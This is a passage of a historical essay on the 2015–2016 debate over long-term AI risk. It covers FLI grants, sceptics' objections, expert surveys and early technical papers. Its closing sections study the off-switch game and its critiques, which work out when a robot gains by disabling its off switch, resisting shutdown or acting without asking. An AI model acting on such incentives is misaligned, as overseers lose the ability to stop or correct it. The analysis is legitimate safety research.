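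One possible effect on public funding was more encouraging. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for wording similar to FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. In 2014, he had doubted that government funders would pay for such work so early.

According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned in July 2015 to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas proved most promising. It did not open a second round until December 2017. FLI wrote in *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that many more institutions and funders had entered AI safety by then, but that most of them concentrated on fairly immediate problems. It therefore restricted the new round to artificial general intelligence,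 meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks.

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 applications for $47 million and ten awards worth $2 million. Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018) confirms that this money came from the original pledge. The largest awards, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's AI governance programme and to Marcus Hutter, who studies mathematical models of universal intelligence. Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford each won a second grant. The two rounds together used at most about $8 million of Musk's $10 million, and neither source accounts for the rest.

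### Standing and conviction

The grants totalled seven million dollars over three years, which was very little compared with the billions that companies were spending on AI, but their form mattered for the subject's academic legitimacy. Earlier funding for work on long-term risk had mostly gone to the risk institutes. Now a professor in an ordinary computer science department could apply, go through expert review and use the money to pay a student, who would then need to publish. A student who wanted to work on the subject could point out that the president of AAAI had a grant for it. Accepting the money also meant appearing on a public list beside MIRI, in a programme that Musk had paid for. Researchers of Dietterich's standing evidently did not think this would hurt them, though some of them might have thought so a few years earlier.

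The grants are poor evidence of what the recipients believed about AI risk. In FLI's press release, Veloso said she was glad to work on the transparency of robots, Rossi welcomed a programme that filled a gap in international funding, and Dietterich explained his work on unknown unknowns. None of them mentioned, or needed to mention, losing control of a superintelligence.

Researchers also tailor proposals to their readers. Selman, who had told Popular Science in January that superintelligence was not much of a worry, received $24,950 to study how quickly AI might move beyond human level. According to his project summary, there is a "general consensus" that progress is accelerating, and researchers expect human-level AI within one or two decades, much sooner than the median of 2045 in FLI's own poll. This doesn't strictly contradict his January statement, which was meant to calm the public,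 but the proposal was a request for money from people who took the danger seriously.

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that nominally addressed safety but covered work the researchers would have done anyway. It gave no names, and such proposals are hard to identify from outside. Ermon's project, for example, led to papers on counting the solutions of logical formulas, which look like ordinary AI research. But he had promised more reliable methods of probabilistic reasoning, and these papers plausibly contribute to them. FLI's rules for its second round included a question from an imaginary applicant about repackaging a "relatively mainstream AI research program". FLI answered that this was "fishing for money" and that it would not fund it.

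## 2015 and 2016: disagreement among AI researchers

While FLI's grantees were starting work, other senior AI researchers were telling reporters that the long-term problem was not worth working on yet, or was barely a problem. Most of their objections come from interviews, short articles and Facebook posts. They are less careful than the arguments they oppose, and some are partly jokes.

### Too distant to work on

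Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection in February 2015. In the Splinter interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on the danger of evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few centuries, he said, and people might be dying there, but nobody can do anything useful about that now. He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

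Ng claimed both that the danger was remote and that early work on it would be unproductive. He cited machine translation as evidence that it was remote. The best programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and that an AI that turns evil might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. He was right that programs needed far more text than people do, and language models still do. But this mattered less than he expected, because companies could supply the text.

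Four years later Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, comparing the problem to an asteroid. If astronomers found one that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Similarly, if a dangerous machine is fifty years away and preparing for it takes forty, work has to start within ten years. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made this point. It predicted human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but said that preparing for it would take several decades of research and coordination.

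Russell also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggested comparing AI research instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

Ng's claim about unproductive work is harder to dismiss. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but in 2015 nobody knew how a superhuman machine would work, and research on the wrong kind of machine might be wasted. It was still odd for Ng to say that nothing useful could be done, because he had helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell now hoped would lead to safe machines.

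### No drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, disputed that intelligent machines would want power. In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he said he expected some AI systems to have emotions, but saw no reason for them to have jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". Pinker raised a similar objection in the Edge debate, and Russell answered both in much the same way, arguing that a machine with an objective needs no such instinct to avoid being switched off.

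In a Facebook post, LeCun argued instead that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, quoted the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) and replied that LeCun was attacking a fear of malevolent machines that nobody he knew actually held. He then quoted Russell on what happens to the variables left out of an objective.

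LeCun's argument about engineering mistakes depends on the assumption that safeguards will work whatever the machine is trying to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires five mistakes and that engineers have a one in ten chance of making each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all five is one in 100,000. But on Russell's account they are not independent, because a capable machine with the wrong objective already has a reason to resist shutdown, acquire resources and get around its safeguards. If one mistake tends to lead to the other four, the chance is closer to one in ten.

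LeCun marked his post as not entirely serious, mainly because of the remedy it proposed. He suggested that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He argued that the narrow AI would win, just as a $30 chess toy beats most people at chess. But finding and defeating an intelligent opponent is a much less narrow task than chess, and LeCun assumed that both machines would have the same computing resources. Muehlhauser did not address the idea. Selman made a similar but more serious proposal to have separate AI modules monitor a system as it runs.

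LeCun was more careful in *Les Enjeux de la Recherche en Intelligence Artificielle*, a text for his 2015–16 professorship at the Collège de France in Paris. He called a Terminator scenario immensely improbable and expected progress to be gradual and open, since no organisation could work out intelligence on its own. Yet he also wrote that in a few decades, when people could consider building truly intelligent machines, they would have to work out how to align the machines' values with human moral values. So he accepted Russell's question and disagreed about when anyone would need the answer. He thought machines would not set their own goals before then, but this does little to answer Russell's argument, which is about people giving machines the wrong goals.

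### What people think machines understand

Rodney Brooks thought the whole alarm came from people misreading recent progress and crediting programs with far more understanding than they have. In the article that Russell had answered on Edge, which Robohub carried, he also cited Doug Lenat's Cyc project. It had spent decades writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences, and the resulting system still lacked even a simple understanding of the world. Brooks added that nobody was seriously trying to connect a system like IBM's Watson, which had won *Jeopardy!*, to a robot like the Roomba.

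He also doubted that faster computers would close the gap. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a hundred years before Russ Tedrake and colleagues at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds routinely do. That took new mathematics about how wings stall as well as more computing power. Brooks thought that in thirty years, "if we are spectacularly lucky", there might be AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

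Brooks was right that the public was confused, as the headlines about the January letter had shown. His point is a reason not to expect danger soon, but it does not show that machines with real understanding would be safe.

In a later argument, which Russell quotes, Brooks did address such machines. He thought no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replied that the program might understand those problems perfectly well and have no reason to care, because its goals don't take them into account. People are often like this too. Spammers, for example, know that everyone hates spam but send it anyway.

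### Present harms

Some researchers thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more immediate harms. Ng worried mainly that machines would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. In an October 2016 interview with Wired, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), President Barack Obama similarly said he thought most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity.

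Early in 2017, Walsh asked 200 authors from leading AI conferences which of 70 occupations machines were likely to threaten within two decades (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). They chose 31 on average, while 101 robotics experts chose 29 and readers of a news website chose between 36 and 37.

Oren Etzioni also complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignored lives that AI might save by preventing medical errors and car accidents. Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He added that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had themselves deprived people of much of the benefit of nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010 the industry added capacity at about a tenth of the rate it had reached just before Chernobyl.

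That is a good answer to Etzioni, but it doesn't address Ng's point about priorities. Someone can accept that both dangers are real and still think researchers should spend their time on unemployment. In practice there was little money to compete for, and some of FLI's grants funded studies of automation and the economy. Public attention was probably scarcer, and superintelligence got more of it than most AI researchers thought it deserved.

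### Dietterich and Horvitz

In October 2015 Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, published a short article, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in Communications of the ACM. Both had signed the January letter. In the article they took neither side, and wrote that researchers had made slow but steady progress on separate "wedges" of intelligence, such as vision and planning, and surprisingly little on general intelligence.

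They were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and, unlike AAAI's 2009 panel, gave a technical reason. They thought it ran counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it gets larger. For some problems, every item added to the input doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items of such a problem, because doubling ten times multiplies the work by 1,024. A machine that kept improving itself might run into many such problems and gain less from each improvement.

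This limit is real, but it need not be anywhere near human ability. Complexity results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and a machine can outperform people without finding those. Go, generalized to boards of any size, is provably intractable in this sense, yet AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after the article appeared. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that nobody had studied the possibility formally, and they allowed that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

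They also pointed out that even a system that is not very intelligent can be dangerous if it controls large weapons systems, a major part of the financial markets or equipment that synthesises biologically active molecules without careful human oversight. Lanier made the same point about actuators, but the two also wanted research on the system making the decisions.

Most of the article is about five nearer risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines taking instructions too literally, badly managed handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. The third risk is the closest to Russell's argument. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible should not drive at 125 miles an hour. Dietterich and Horvitz called this the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem and said that many stories about superintelligence out of control were variations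 on it. They proposed that AI systems should work out what people intend, judge whether most people would find a request reasonable, and stop to ask when unsure.

So the president of AAAI accepted the central mechanism of Russell's argument, as an ordinary engineering problem. He and Horvitz differed from Russell mainly over urgency. They asked computer scientists to concentrate on the nearer risks, but also to keep investigating a loss of control, however slight and distant that danger might seem. They did not discuss whether asking for directions would still work with a machine capable enough to see the answer as an obstacle. Russell and colleagues had raised that problem in their research priorities under the heading of control.

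### The letter on autonomous weapons

Researchers who disagreed about superintelligence agreed more readily about weapons. In July 2015 FLI published a second open letter, *Autonomous Weapons* (2015), to coincide with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. It covered weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet certain criteria, but not cruise missiles, or drones whose targets a person chooses. The signatories warned of an arms race and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

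This demand was far more specific than anything in the January letter, yet several thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. They included Russell, Hinton, Norvig, Hassabis and LeCun, although LeCun thought a robot takeover extremely unlikely. Walsh, who had doubted in January that AI would soon be a threat, helped organise the new letter. Selman seems to have been right when he told the San Juan conference that researchers might be able to agree on banning autonomous lethal drones and on little else.

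One reason is that nobody had to believe in a forecast. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible within years, with techniques that researchers already understood. Nobody had to believe that a machine would disobey its owner either, so the danger and its remedies were familiar. The signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no wish to build weapons and who have supported treaties against them.

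Professional interest probably helped too. The signatories feared that AI weapons would cause a public backlash against the whole field. In the debate on superintelligence, many researchers worried about the same backlash but blamed the people giving the warnings. Concern for the field's reputation could therefore lead a researcher both to support a ban on AI weapons and to complain about Bostrom.

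Not everyone agreed. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had long argued that autonomous weapons might eventually kill fewer civilians than frightened or angry soldiers do. He disputed what the weapons would do in war, but everyone involved accepted that somebody could build them.

### Two surveys

By 2016 both sides in the argument over superintelligence were claiming that most experts agreed with them. Bostrom's evidence was the survey that MIRI had cited after the Edge debate, which he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had run in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human professions no worse than an ordinary person would. They also asked how good or bad its effect on humanity would be in the long run. They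 sent the questions to four groups, which gave rather different answers:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a "bad" or "extremely bad" effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
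| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised this as experts giving a 31% chance of a bad outcome. That overstates what the AI establishment thought. The largest group of respondents had chosen to attend conferences on general AI, and the two most pessimistic groups had attended conferences organised by Müller, Bostrom or both. The most-cited authors are closer to the AI establishment, but only 29 of them replied, and people who thought the subject silly may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and let Müller and Bostrom print his refusal. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who stayed silent disagreed.

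Etzioni ran his own survey in March 2016. On his behalf, AAAI wrote to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for people who have made sustained contributions to AI, usually for at least ten years. Eighty replied, or 41%, and according to Walsh they included Hinton, Norvig and Brooks. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, there was a single question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. The answers were:

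| Answer | Share | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that 92.5% of the Fellows had therefore in effect said there was nothing to worry about.

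Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was surprised that Etzioni took this to mean he was unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity, and that he could as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

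They were also right that the two surveys hardly conflict. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, 34 years away in 2016, and only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within another thirty years. Most people with those views would choose "more than 25 years". Etzioni's sample was better, with a higher response rate and no conference enthusiasts, but his question was too crude to show a disagreement even if there was one.

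Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own figures. They wrote that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited researchers saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome, but did not say that only 29 had responded. More than half of 29 could be as few as 15 people. The magazine gave Dafoe's post at Yale, but he was also a research associate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which noted this when it announced the article.

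Their main point does not depend on these figures. When superintelligence will arrive and whether it will be dangerous are separate questions. Somebody might expect it in 2025 and think it harmless, or expect it in 2070 and think it would probably kill everyone. Judged by their answers to Etzioni's question, the first person would have seemed more alarmed. Dafoe and Russell observed that, by his reasoning, people should also ignore any climate catastrophe more than 25 years away.

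Etzioni's reply was friendly, and he apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk, but did not answer the objection that his data were about something else.

### The forecasts ten years later

The Fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, since it had not done so by March 2026. Their longer forecasts look much less secure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is close to the definition of superintelligence the Fellows were given, and arrival by then would fall inside the "10–25 years" that only six of them chose.

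The AI Futures Project may be wrong, and its writers have long expected fast progress. But there is already a good deal of evidence against Ng's estimate of centuries. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job, and many professions involve physical work, where Brooks's doubts have held up best. According to Robohub, the third report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study (November 2026) still lists embodied AI, which acts in the physical world, among the open grand challenges.

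In Walsh's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 among AI researchers, 2065 among roboticists and 2039 among readers of the news website. Walsh recommended dampening the public's expectations, but as of the end of 2026, the readers' date looks more sensible than the researchers'.

The people who worried about AI did not forecast its arrival much better. Russell had also answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the experts in his own survey put too little weight on late dates. But a wrong forecast would weaken Ng's case for waiting more than their case for starting early, which did not rely on a date. If machines of this kind arrive around 2030, Ng's remark about Mars came only about fifteen years before them. That would not have been enough time for the several decades of research that the World Economic Forum article called for, even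 if everyone had started at once. None of this shows that the machines will be dangerous.

### Two official verdicts

Two reports in the autumn of 2016 gave the sceptics near-official backing. The One Hundred Year Study (AI100), which Horvitz had started at Stanford, published its first report in September. Its seventeen authors included Brooks, Etzioni and Brynjolfsson, who had helped to organise the San Juan conference. They considered eight areas of life in a typical North American city in 2030, including transport, health care and education. In the summary, which AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) reproduces, they called frightening portrayals of AI fictional and wrote that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

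Russell was astonished. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible, and he compared the panel to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. The panel gave no argument for its claim, and he suspected its members of tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against what looked like an attack.

Russell was right about the missing argument. A panel looking fourteen years ahead did not need to say what was possible in principle, and the 2014 op-ed had already given a decent reason to think that machines could surpass the brain. But the opinion was less new than he thought. Twenty of Etzioni's eighty Fellows had answered "never" six months earlier. Müller and Bostrom also published figures from a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI, where 50 of 123 participants said machines would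 never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The panel may also have meant something narrower than Russell took it to mean, since "a race of superhuman robots" suggests the robots in films more than a program that makes very good decisions.

The tone has since changed. The study's third report describes AI as a technology that has outrun "both expectations and governance", according to a notice in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

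The White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, describes a "dystopian vision" of superintelligence in which people lose control of their destiny at best and become extinct at worst, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). It contrasts this with a more positive view, "held by many researchers", in which intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates. It concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

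The committee reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified: deal with existing safety and security problems, and fund research on longer-term ones. Unlike the Stanford panel, it did not say that superintelligence was unlikely or impossible. Its position is compatible with most of what Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had asked for. It is also convenient for a government, which never has to decide who is right, but it works only while both views call for the same policies. Etzioni was pleased with the report, and told Dafoe and Russell that it had partly eased his concern about the media's misrepresentation of Bostrom's work.

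## 2016: the first papers at mainstream conferences

The White House committee wanted the government to fund research on longer-term risks, and by October 2016 some of that research already existed. In June, researchers at Berkeley, Google, Oxford and elsewhere had released three papers on problems from the research priorities of January 2015, and a fourth followed in November. Three of the four went through review at established AI conferences. Reviewers could judge whether the proofs were right and the experiments supported the claims, as with any other submission, without needing an opinion about superintelligence.

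### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell hoped that machines would learn people's values by inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is the best possible. There are usually many. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because nobody could then do better by acting differently. An algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the reward functions.

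Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two other flaws. First, a robot that watched its owner make coffee every morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the human's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. The standard method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone making coffee efficiently does not show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

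Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student of Russell's, and his other co-authors, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, were also in Berkeley's computer science department. They posted the paper on 9 June 2016 and presented it that December in Barcelona at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. It turns the game that Russell had outlined in San Juan into a formal definition. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is a tuple

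*M* = ⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of preferences the human might have. The actual preferences, θ, stay fixed, and only the human knows them.
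- *R* gives the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ.
- *P*₀ is the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come. Both players know it.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on future rewards.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The robot can earn more reward if it knows θ, and its evidence about θ comes from the human's actions. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the rules specify neither.

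The main result is that a human who simply demonstrates good behaviour may teach less than one who acts in order to teach. The proof uses an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples:

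| Human makes | Worth at once | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth of robot's work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, because that is better for the moment. The robot concludes that the human much prefers staples and makes only staples. Making one of each would have lost the human 0.02 and gained 4.10. In general, making one of each is better when 51 is at least 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignores the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

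One of the paper's reviewers asked whether this result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities. In this example it does. If the robot could make only 45 of each, in proportion to what the human can make, 90 staples would still be worth 45.90 but the mixture would be worth only 45, so the human would gain nothing by teaching.

The effect also appears in the paper's experiment, where the demonstrator steers the same robot that later acts alone. The robot moves around a grid on which some areas are worth more than others. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator also visits the second-best area. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, and the robot did clearly better after the instructive demonstrations. It learned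 best when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many reward functions that would lead to the same path. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well real people would teach.

The four reviewers treated the paper as a contribution to robot learning and did not discuss long-term risk. Their reviews, which NeurIPS (2016) has published, were rather lukewarm. Two reviewers complained about the lack of real data or motivating examples, one called the theoretical results "quite straightforward", and another thought the proof of the first theorem was wrong or unclear. But they judged the paper by the usual standards, and the conference accepted it.

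The first theorem shows that finding the best joint strategy in a CIRL game reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker, with a hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. The reduction works because only the human has private information. When both players have some, finding their best joint strategy is extremely hard in general. The reduced problem is still difficult, and the reduction assumes that somebody can program both players to coordinate, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality".

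*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve these games and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Theorists still study the subject under the name of assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

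### The off-switch game

LeCun had told Business Insider that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one into them. The same four researchers, including Abbeel, who was by then also at OpenAI, cited that interview in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and set out to replace the informal argument with a calculation. They posted the paper on 24 November 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, and presented it at an AAAI workshop in February 2017. In August it appeared in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Melbourne.

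In the game, a robot has a plan that is worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth E[*U*] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait. A rational human then lets it continue if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, *U* or 0. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

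E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The gain is never negative. max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, the gain is strictly positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The robot treats the human's decision as information about *U*.

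Suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, the human approves the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

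0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε,

which is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4. A human who decides by tossing a coin makes waiting worth just 1, and the robot does better to disable the switch.

The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. If the robot were 95% sure that the plan was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10ε, so it would wait only for a human who was wrong less than 5% of the time. A completely certain robot would not wait for a human who ever made mistakes. This may be reasonable, as in the paper's example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the child to be able to switch it off. But it also means that the off switch is least secure when the robot is confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

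The paper also covers a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human lets the plan go ahead with probability π(*U*). The gain from waiting is then

σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π′ measures how strongly the human's decision depends on *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the interruptions were random, like lightning strikes. The first is what it gains because they aren't random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

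A robot with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty lowered the value of the robot's work, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

A robot that is uncertain about its objective doesn't need a reward for shutting down, so this approach avoids the problem described in the research priorities, that such a reward tends to be too small or too large. But the game lasts only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, according to the paper, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

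### Objections and extensions

The theorem is correct, so critics have focused on its assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues from Linköping University and the Australian National University objected that the original paper did not treat the human as a full player in the game. They also considered the bell curve and the formula for human error unrealistic, and redid the analysis more generally.

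Ryan Carey raised a more serious objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), written with funding from MIRI. He asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the robot's set of possible objectives. In his example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a cautious alternative is worth 1. Because of a sign error, a faulty robot believes the plan is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain, but both values are positive, so nothing it can learn from an order to shut down will change its decision. If one robot in ten has this fault, the human loses 50 in 5% of cases. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the human can gain from the other 95%.

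Carey argued that people need an off switch mainly when everything else has failed, and that one such failure is giving the robot a wrong set of objectives. He showed that a robot hard-coded to obey an order to switch off does better, averaging 0.9, but only as long as it cannot avoid situations where people can give the order. The off-switch theorem doesn't protect against a wrong set of objectives, and it is hard to see how any argument that relies on the robot's own beliefs could.

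Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017) were less troubled by disobedience, because a robot whose beliefs are correct does at least as well by sometimes overruling a fallible human as by always obeying. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records disagreement over whether this is desirable, which depends largely on how likely one thinks the robot's beliefs are to be correct. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) listed conditions under which a CIRL robot shuts down when it should. Among other things, the human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the robot must know everything the human has observed.

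Russell himself helped to weaken the result. He was a co-author when Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, someone wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the robot knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

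| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human, who can't see the code, should refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the robot instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational human and shared goals, the best strategy sometimes involves acting without asking the human. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the robot defer less. They note another assumption, that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, which Freedman and Gleave had shown to be necessary in 2022. In the earlier example with a gain of 4, a robot would stop asking if each question reduced the payoff by more than 4.

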